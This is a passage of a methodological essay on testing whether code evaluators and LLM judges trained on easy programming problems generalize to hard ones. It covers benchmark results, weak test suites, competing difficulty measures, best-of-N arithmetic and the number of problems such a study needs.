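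For twelve of the judges, Jiang and colleagues report accuracy separately for programs by three generators. The average was 79.5% on programs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best judge, but it was right on only 72.9% of its own pairs, compared with 90.5% of Claude's. The average gap for the twelve judges was almost the same, so this isn't a sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

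Two things could explain the difference between generators. A strong generator's mistakes tend to be subtler, and Jiang and colleagues chose their generators partly for that reason. The problems also differ, because the researchers kept a problem for a given generator only if that generator's attempts included both a correct program and a wrong one. A generator that solves all the easy problems every time therefore contributes pairs only for harder ones. One could separate these explanations by comparing the generators on the problems for which each of them wrote both correct and wrong programs.

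Finding one correct program among several is harder than judging one pair. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred the correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude's programs but only 42% with its own.

### "Hard" as a name for what judges get wrong

CodeJudgeBench divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard, but these labels don't describe the problems. Instead of using LiveCodeBench's difficulty tiers, Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the best judges had got them right. These are some of their results for pairs of generated programs:

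| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.2% | 76.9% | 36.6% | 67.1% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 70.3% | 55.2% | 49.2% | 57.8% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 50.7% | 54.0% |

This method guarantees a steep fall in accuracy from easy to hard pairs, at least for the judges whose answers decided the labels. It can also push a judge's accuracy below chance. The DeepSeek model was right on only 36.6% of the hard pairs, because the hard group collects the pairs on which good judges make mistakes, and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. AceCodeRM-7B, a trained evaluator, was close to chance throughout, so it beat the DeepSeek model by 14 points on the hard pairs, though it was 13 points worse overall.

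This is the same circularity that arises when researchers select hard problems by a generator's failures, except that it affects judging instead of solving. The hard group can show where the best judges of 2025 had room to improve, but not that they did worse because the problems were harder. To test that, an experimenter would have to re-sort the pairs by LiveCodeBench's own tiers.

The weak results for AceCodeRM are still interesting because it is the kind of code evaluator that easy-to-hard tests study. Its developers trained it on 89,000 pairs of programs written by GPT-4o, an older model than any of the generators here. It may have done poorly because the newer generators' mistakes are subtler. It may also have done poorly because it scores each program without writing any reasoning, since the models that reasoned at length did much better in this benchmark.

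### Wrong programs that pass the tests

All of these results depend on using tests to determine which programs are correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) points out that when the tests are too weak to catch an error, a judge that correctly rejects the program is marked as mistaken.

Near-miss programs are the most likely to be wrongly marked correct. The faulty meeting program fails one random test in six, so it has a 69% chance of passing two random tests and a 1% chance of passing 25. Many APPS test problems have only two tests.

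The AlphaCode paper checked by hand how often accepted programs were wrong. For each dataset, its researchers picked 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. In APPS, 60% of these programs were wrong. In CodeContests, 62% were wrong when the only tests were those that Codeforces shows in full. The researchers then made new tests by altering existing inputs and removed problems from the test set that still had too few tests. This cut the share to 4%, or two of the 50 programs. A further 42% of the accepted programs gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's time limits.

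Later studies of CodeContests measured a different quantity, the share of all wrong programs that the tests reject. *CodeContests-O* (2026) puts the average at 81.5%, and *CodeHacker* (2026) puts it at roughly 76 to 78% on a sample of 2,000 problems. So around a fifth of wrong programs pass. This figure can't be compared directly with the 4% because the two have different denominators. The AlphaCode researchers also checked problems that had about twice as many tests as a typical training problem, and they counted slow programs separately.

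The tests also reject some correct solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the correct solutions supplied with CodeContests on the dataset's own tests. For 35 of the 122 test problems that had Python solutions, at least one correct solution failed. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use altered inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the statement specifies a positive number.

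In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tests to fix both kinds of error. One language model writes a program that produces test inputs, including special cases and very large inputs. A second model writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the rules in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the original CodeContests tests passed these checks. They also wrote programs to recognise correct answers to problems that have more than one.

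Wang and colleagues then ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on both sets of tests. The original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems. The new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on almost twice as many problems as the original tests did. According to *CodeContests-O*, the largest version of the new tests rejects about 89% of wrong programs on average, up from 81.5%.

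Adding tests keeps exposing more wrong programs. *OJBench* (2025) found that every model's score fell as the number of tests rose. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) cites an audit in which AtCoder's official contest tests accepted many faulty submissions. *AetherCode* (2025) reports tests that correctly classify every program in its collection, but writing them required experts as well as automatic generation.

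### Do label errors grow with difficulty?

There is a simple reason to expect more wrong labels on hard problems even if the tests are equally good. Let p be the generator success rate on a problem and a the share of wrong programs that its tests accept. If the tests accept all correct programs, then

share of accepted programs that are wrong = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p).

If the tests accept a = 2% of wrong programs, then for 1,000 programs on an easy problem, where p = 60% are correct, they accept 600 correct programs and 8 wrong ones, so 1.3% of the accepted programs are wrong. On a hard problem with p = 1%, they accept 10 correct programs and about 20 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the "correct" labels are false.

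An evaluator's measured accuracy then falls even if its skill doesn't. Suppose it prefers the correct program in 90% of genuine pairs. When the program labeled correct is actually wrong, so are both programs in the pair, and the evaluator's choice is effectively random. Its measured accuracy would be 89% on the easy problem and 63% on the hard one. Someone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the evaluator generalizes badly.

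In best-of-N, wrong labels raise strict accuracy instead, because the evaluator gets credit for picking a wrong program that passes the tests. But they raise a random pick's accuracy more, so the evaluator's lead over a random pick shrinks. For example, if one of 16 candidates is correct and two wrong ones also pass, a random pick appears to succeed 19% of the time rather than 6%, while a perfect evaluator scores 100% either way.

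The tests may not be equally good at every difficulty level. Hard problems tend to have more special cases and tighter time limits, so they need better tests. The AlphaCode paper says that simpler problems tend to have fewer false positives, but it doesn't measure this. On the other hand, a weak generator's programs for a hard problem often fail at once, like the one that printed 256 for the domino board, so a could be lower for hard problems. But to bring the hard problem in the example down to 1.3% false labels, the tests would have to accept only about one wrong program in 7,400, instead of one in 50.

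Existing data are enough to check directly whether tests get weaker as problem ratings rise, at least for programs written by people. Wang and colleagues published both error rates for every problem in CodeContests+, and many of those problems have Codeforces ratings.

Aletheia is better protected against faulty tests than most experiments, since Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of correct human submissions and rejected more than 90% of wrong ones. Up to a tenth of wrong submissions could still pass, and this is most likely to matter in the hard set. If a generator writes many programs that fail only a few of a problem's tests, it has probably also written some with mistakes that no test catches. Such a program would enter a list as the correct answer, and an evaluator that noticed the mistake would lose a point. Running new tests on the programs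 in the hard lists that the best evaluator got wrong would show how many of its errors are real.

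## How the choice of difficulty measure changes the verdict

The usual case for saying that evaluators generalize from easy problems to hard ones has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The test problems are harder than the training problems in the sense that matters.
2. The evaluator improves the selection of programs for those problems.
3. The improvement comes from judging the programs, and not from recalling published solutions or relying on surface cues such as length.
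4. Therefore, an evaluator trained on easy problems can judge programs for hard ones.

Sun and colleagues used roughly this argument to conclude from their weighted-voting results in mathematics that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

The conclusion also requires that training on easy problems caused the improvement. A language model may judge programs for hard problems well before that training. In the GENIES code shift, the untrained model did slightly better than the trained one, although both beat random guessing. An experiment that compares the evaluator only with a random pick can't show whether training helped.

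### What each measure supports

Each difficulty measure gives evidence for some of these premises and leaves others open:

| Measure | What a split by it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset tier | The hard problems are roughly harder for people | Whether differences in site, answer format or number of tests explain the result |
| Problem rating | The hard problems are harder for contestants | Whether they are also harder for a language model |
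| Solution length | The hard problems have more code to check | Whether they are harder to solve, and whether the evaluator uses length as a cue |
| Generator success rate | The hard problems are harder for that generator | Whether people could label them, and whether a poor result only reflects a shortage of correct programs |
| Item response theory | The hard problems are harder for many models | Whether people could label them |
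| Release date | The evaluator can't have memorized solutions to the new problems | Whether any of the problems are hard |

If the worry is that people can't label the hardest tasks reliably, ratings are the best available evidence that the test problems are harder to label. They are only a proxy, since they measure how hard problems are for contestants to solve. An experimenter also needs release dates, because only they help rule out recall.

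### Ten problems and four verdicts

Suppose that an experimenter tests an evaluator on ten problems. For each one, the experimenter forms many pairs of a correct and a wrong program and records how often the evaluator gives the correct program the higher score. The evaluator's training cutoff is the end of 2024. All of these numbers are invented:

| Problem | Tier | Rating | Lines in solution | Released | Accuracy |
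|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Introductory | 800 | 45 | 2018 | 90% |
| B | Introductory | 900 | 8 | 2020 | 88% |
| C | Introductory | 1000 | 6 | 2025 | 74% |
| D | Interview | 1300 | 12 | 2025 | 70% |
| E | Interview | 1400 | 48 | 2025 | 68% |
| F | Introductory | 1700 | 52 | 2019 | 82% |
| G | Introductory | 1800 | 60 | 2021 | 86% |
| H | Interview | 2100 | 18 | 2026 | 72% |
| I | Competition | 2300 | 70 | 2022 | 84% |
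| J | Competition | 2500 | 22 | 2026 | 66% |

Each measure splits the problems into two groups of five. Interview and competition problems count as hard by tier. For rating and length, the hard group is the five problems with the highest values. For release date, the groups are the problems released before and after the cutoff.

| Measure | Easy (or old) problems | Hard (or new) problems | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Gap |
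|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | A, B, C, F, G | D, E, H, I, J | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Rating | A, B, C, D, E | F, G, H, I, J | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Length | B, C, D, H, J | A, E, F, G, I | 74% | 82% | −8 points |
| Release date | A, B, F, G, I | C, D, E, H, J | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

The evaluator seems to generalize badly when difficulty is measured by tier and perfectly when it is measured by rating. When difficulty is measured by length, the evaluator does better on hard problems than on easy ones. An experimenter couldn't tell from a significance test that something is wrong. A t-test on the tier split gives a p-value of about 0.02, so someone who had only the tiers could report a significant drop from easy to hard problems.

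Moving the cut-off also changes the verdict. Splitting the problems down the middle by rating showed no gap in accuracy, but average accuracy is 84% on the three lowest-rated problems and 74% on the three highest-rated, a gap of 10 points.

Most of the disagreement among the three measures comes from release dates. Four of the five problems in the upper tiers are newer than the cutoff, compared with two of the five high-rated ones and one of the five long ones. If old and new problems get equal weight, as in the earlier two-by-two table, the gap is about 4 points by tier, 3 by rating and 2.5 by length. The measures then nearly agree, although some combinations of age and difficulty contain only one problem. Real problems also differ in topic, site and answer format, and the experimenter may not have recorded the one that matters most.

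Difficulty measures can disagree this much on real data. Kordi and colleagues compared answer length with difficulty estimated from thousands of models' results. The rank correlation was 0.56 for competition mathematics but −0.28 for a broad set of academic questions. If questions with longer answers were classed as hard, the hard group would tend to contain the harder mathematics questions but the easier academic ones.

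### The generator's success rate

Results from best-of-N also depend on the generator success rate, which usually falls as problems get harder. Let p be that rate for one problem. A perfect evaluator choosing among N independent programs fails only if all N are wrong, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 16 programs, this is 97% if p = 0.2 and 28% if p = 0.02.

A realistic evaluator also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs with p = 0.2, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of its acceptances are right. With p = 0.02, it is just as good at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but it accepts 18 of the 20 correct programs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 16% of its acceptances are right.

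Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects for a system that submits a random program from those the evaluator accepts, and fails if it accepts none. Let a be the share of all programs that are both correct and accepted, and s the share that are accepted. The system then succeeds with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted programs that are correct. The second is the chance of accepting at least one program. Drawing more programs brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first, so this evaluator can't exceed 16% on a problem with p = 0.02.

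Here are the results for this evaluator with 16 programs per problem:

| Generator success rate | Random pick | Perfect evaluator | This evaluator | Gain over random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 100% | 97% | 17 points |
| 0.2 | 20% | 97% | 69% | 49 points |
| 0.02 | 2% | 28% | 13% | 11 points |

If an experimenter's easy problems had p = 0.8 and the hard ones had p = 0.2, they would find that the evaluator helped almost three times as much on the hard problems. If the hard problems had p = 0.02 instead, the evaluator would seem to help less on them than on the easy ones. With a large number of programs, the gain peaks at 50 points when p = 0.25. The same effect could explain part of the larger benefit that Sun and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems, since majority voting already does well on easy problems and leaves the evaluator less room to improve.

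The Supervision Gap Recovered changes with p as well. Suppose an untrained evaluator accepts correct programs 3 times as often as wrong ones, an easy-trained evaluator 9 times as often, and a hard-trained one 12 times as often. With a large number of programs, easy training recovers 0.88 of the gap at p = 0.8, 0.82 at p = 0.2 and 0.70 at p = 0.02. A researcher could mistake this decline for a loss of skill on harder problems, although the evaluators are the same at every value of p.

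Averaging p over problems before using these formulas gives the wrong answer. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Experimenters should estimate p separately for each problem.

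### Scores that can be compared across difficulty levels

Within-problem accuracy, used in the ten-problem example, is the best score for comparing easy problems with hard ones. Every pair contains one correct program and one wrong one, so the score doesn't depend on how rare correct programs are. If ties count as half, the evaluator that accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones scores 90% at every value of p.

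When a pair contains solutions to different problems, an evaluator can score higher by recognising which problem is easier. Iyengar measured this effect for a model that judges attempted fixes to real software bugs. The model gave the correct fix the higher score in 79% of pairs drawn from all the problems, but in 75% of pairs from the same problem.

Balanced accuracy also avoids the direct effect of p, but it depends on where the evaluator sets its threshold for accepting a program. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from a stronger and a weaker generator. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the models accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often than the weaker generator's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would produce. The stronger generator's wrong answers had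 seemed harder to reject mainly because the models gave all of its answers higher scores, whether correct or wrong.

The two acceptance rates used to compute balanced accuracy can also change independently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 language models to judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. On harder questions, the models accepted a smaller share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. An evaluator that becomes stricter this way loses balanced accuracy, but it could still choose equally well in best-of-N if its scores fell by the same amount for every candidate.

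Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by the average success rate of the same 15 models, so a question's difficulty partly reflects whether the judging model could answer it. Their result might be weaker with a human measure of difficulty, and they didn't test code.

Overall classification accuracy is a poor measure of how well an evaluator generalizes to harder problems. An evaluator that rejects every program is right about 80% of the time when 20% of programs are correct (p = 0.2) and 98% of the time when 2% are correct (p = 0.02), so it appears to improve as problems get harder. Strict accuracy under best-of-N is still useful for comparing two evaluators on the same candidates, but its drop from easy to hard problems depends on both the evaluator's skill and the generator's.

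However, high within-problem accuracy doesn't guarantee good best-of-N selection. Suppose one of 16 candidates is correct and the evaluator scores it above any given wrong one 95% of the time. If those comparisons were independent, the correct program would outscore all 15 wrong ones only 46% of the time. Best-of-N depends on the few wrong programs with the highest scores, which have little effect on an average over pairs. A study of easy-to-hard generalization should report both measures and use within-problem accuracy to compare results across difficulty levels.

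### A better test

An experimenter could train an evaluator on only the low-rated problems from a large set of rated contest problems, then plot its within-problem accuracy against rating. The experimenter would report the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems at several cut-offs, such as counting the top half, the top 30% or the top 10% of ratings as hard. A gap that appears at only one cut-off is weak evidence about difficulty in general.

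The experimenter would then repeat the analysis with a second measure on the same problems, preferably the success rates of models unrelated to the generator and the evaluator. Trying several measures and cut-offs makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so the experimenter should name the main comparison before seeing any scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can correct p-values for the number of comparisons, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out.

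The candidate programs also need matching. The experimenter can remove the effect of success rate by giving the evaluator equal numbers of correct and wrong programs for each problem. Zhou and colleagues used four correct and four wrong answers wherever their models had produced enough of both. The wrong programs should pass similar shares of the tests at every difficulty level, because otherwise the mistakes might be subtler or cruder on hard problems. Correct and wrong programs should also have similar lengths. All the programs for one problem should come from the same generator, as they do in the lists of Venkatkrishna and colleagues, so that the evaluator can't succeed by recognising the style of a better generator.

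The usual untrained and hard-trained evaluators should judge the same programs as the easy-trained one. The hard-trained evaluator is essential because accuracy can drop from easy to hard problems even when the training generalizes. If an easy-trained evaluator falls from 80% to 70% and a hard-trained one reaches only 71% on the hard problems, then the hard problems are harder to judge, and nearly all of the skill that training can provide has carried over. For a fair comparison, the two evaluators need training sets with similar numbers of correct programs.

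Both the easy and the hard test problems must be newer than the training data of every model involved.

Finally, the experimenter should calculate uncertainty over problems rather than over programs or pairs, because pairs of programs for the same problem are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar case, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

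When Iyengar repeatedly split 140 CodeContests problems into random halves, the largest gap in the same system's success rate between halves was 3 to 8 points, depending on how many programs the system could sample. A five-point gap between 70 easy problems and 70 hard ones could therefore be due to chance rather than difficulty.

### How many hard problems are needed?

Suppose that the experimenter wants to detect a five-point difference between the easy-trained and hard-trained evaluators on hard problems. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

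n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.05².

V is the variance of the difference between the two evaluators' results on a single problem. V is small when the evaluators tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that V is usually close to A(1 − A), where A is the accuracy of either model. If both evaluators pick a correct program for about 70% of the hard problems, V is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and n is about 660.

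Repeating the test on each problem with new candidates can reduce that number. On one set of mathematics problems, Wang found that random variation between a model's answers to the same question contributed at least four times as much to V as differences between questions. If the same were true of evaluators, averaging over ten fresh batches of candidates would reduce V to about 0.06 and the requirement to about 185 problems. This estimate is optimistic, because an evaluator that misreads a problem will probably make the same mistake with every batch.

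Comparing one evaluator's accuracy on easy problems with its accuracy on hard ones takes more data. The two groups contain different problems, so their variances add up. The table gives approximate requirements for detecting five points in each case:

| Comparison | Assumption | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators on the same hard problems, one choice per problem | Both are about 70% accurate | 660 hard |
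| Two evaluators on the same hard problems, ten batches per problem | Four fifths of V comes from the choice of candidates | 185 hard |
| One evaluator on easy and hard problems, one choice per problem | It is 80% accurate on easy problems and 75% on hard ones | 1,090 easy and 1,090 hard |
| One evaluator on easy and hard problems, many pairs per problem | Accuracy varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points | 250 easy and 250 hard |

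These figures also apply to a researcher who hopes to find no difference. A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that easy training was as good as hard training, since a small experiment would miss most real differences. The researcher should instead check whether the 95% confidence interval excludes a five-point deficit. If the two evaluators are equally good, about 660 hard problems with one choice each give an 80% chance of excluding that deficit.

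Existing test sets are much smaller. Sun and colleagues used 100 competition problems, and the latest public release of LiveCodeBench added 80 hard ones. With one choice per problem and accuracies near 70%, the smallest differences these sets can detect are about 13 and 14 points, respectively. *evalci*, which includes a calculator for the required test-set size, cites earlier evidence that language-processing test sets of standard size are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

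### Cost and scarcity

This experiment would require a lot of computation. If a generator solves a problem 2% of the time, it needs 200 attempts on average to produce four correct programs. For 660 such problems, that means 132,000 programs, and running each on 25 tests takes 3.3 million test runs. The hard-trained evaluator requires even more computation because it needs correct programs for a separate set of hard problems.

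Running that many programs is feasible. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on a local machine, using a public collection with 10,000 samples per problem from each of three models. An experimenter could develop and check the whole method on this collection before paying for new samples. The collection couldn't provide the final result, because its problems are old and the three models never solved most of them.

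The shortage of new, very hard problems is more difficult to overcome. Contests produce only a limited number, and each model with a later training cutoff makes some of them unusable. An experimenter could build the evaluator from an older base model and use every contest since that model's cutoff, but the evaluator would be weaker than current ones. Automatically evolved problems could add to the supply if someone checks their tests and difficulty.

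A few successes on very hard problems may be impressive for the generator that wrote the programs, but they are weak evidence that the evaluator can judge them. As Wang points out, nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because it couldn't have guessed the answer. But an evaluator chooses from a short list, so it can succeed by guessing. If one candidate in 16 is correct, random picks will find it on about 3 problems out of 50.

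Hard problems may be hard to judge in practice precisely because correct programs are rare and the wrong ones contain subtle mistakes, and matching removes both of these differences. A matched experiment can therefore show an evaluator's skill carrying over perfectly, even though the evaluator would usually choose a wrong program in real use. The experimenter should also run ordinary best-of-N on the same problems with unmatched candidates. If the easy-trained evaluator does as well as the hard-trained one on matched pairs but both do badly in best-of-N, a better generator would probably help more than labels for hard problems.
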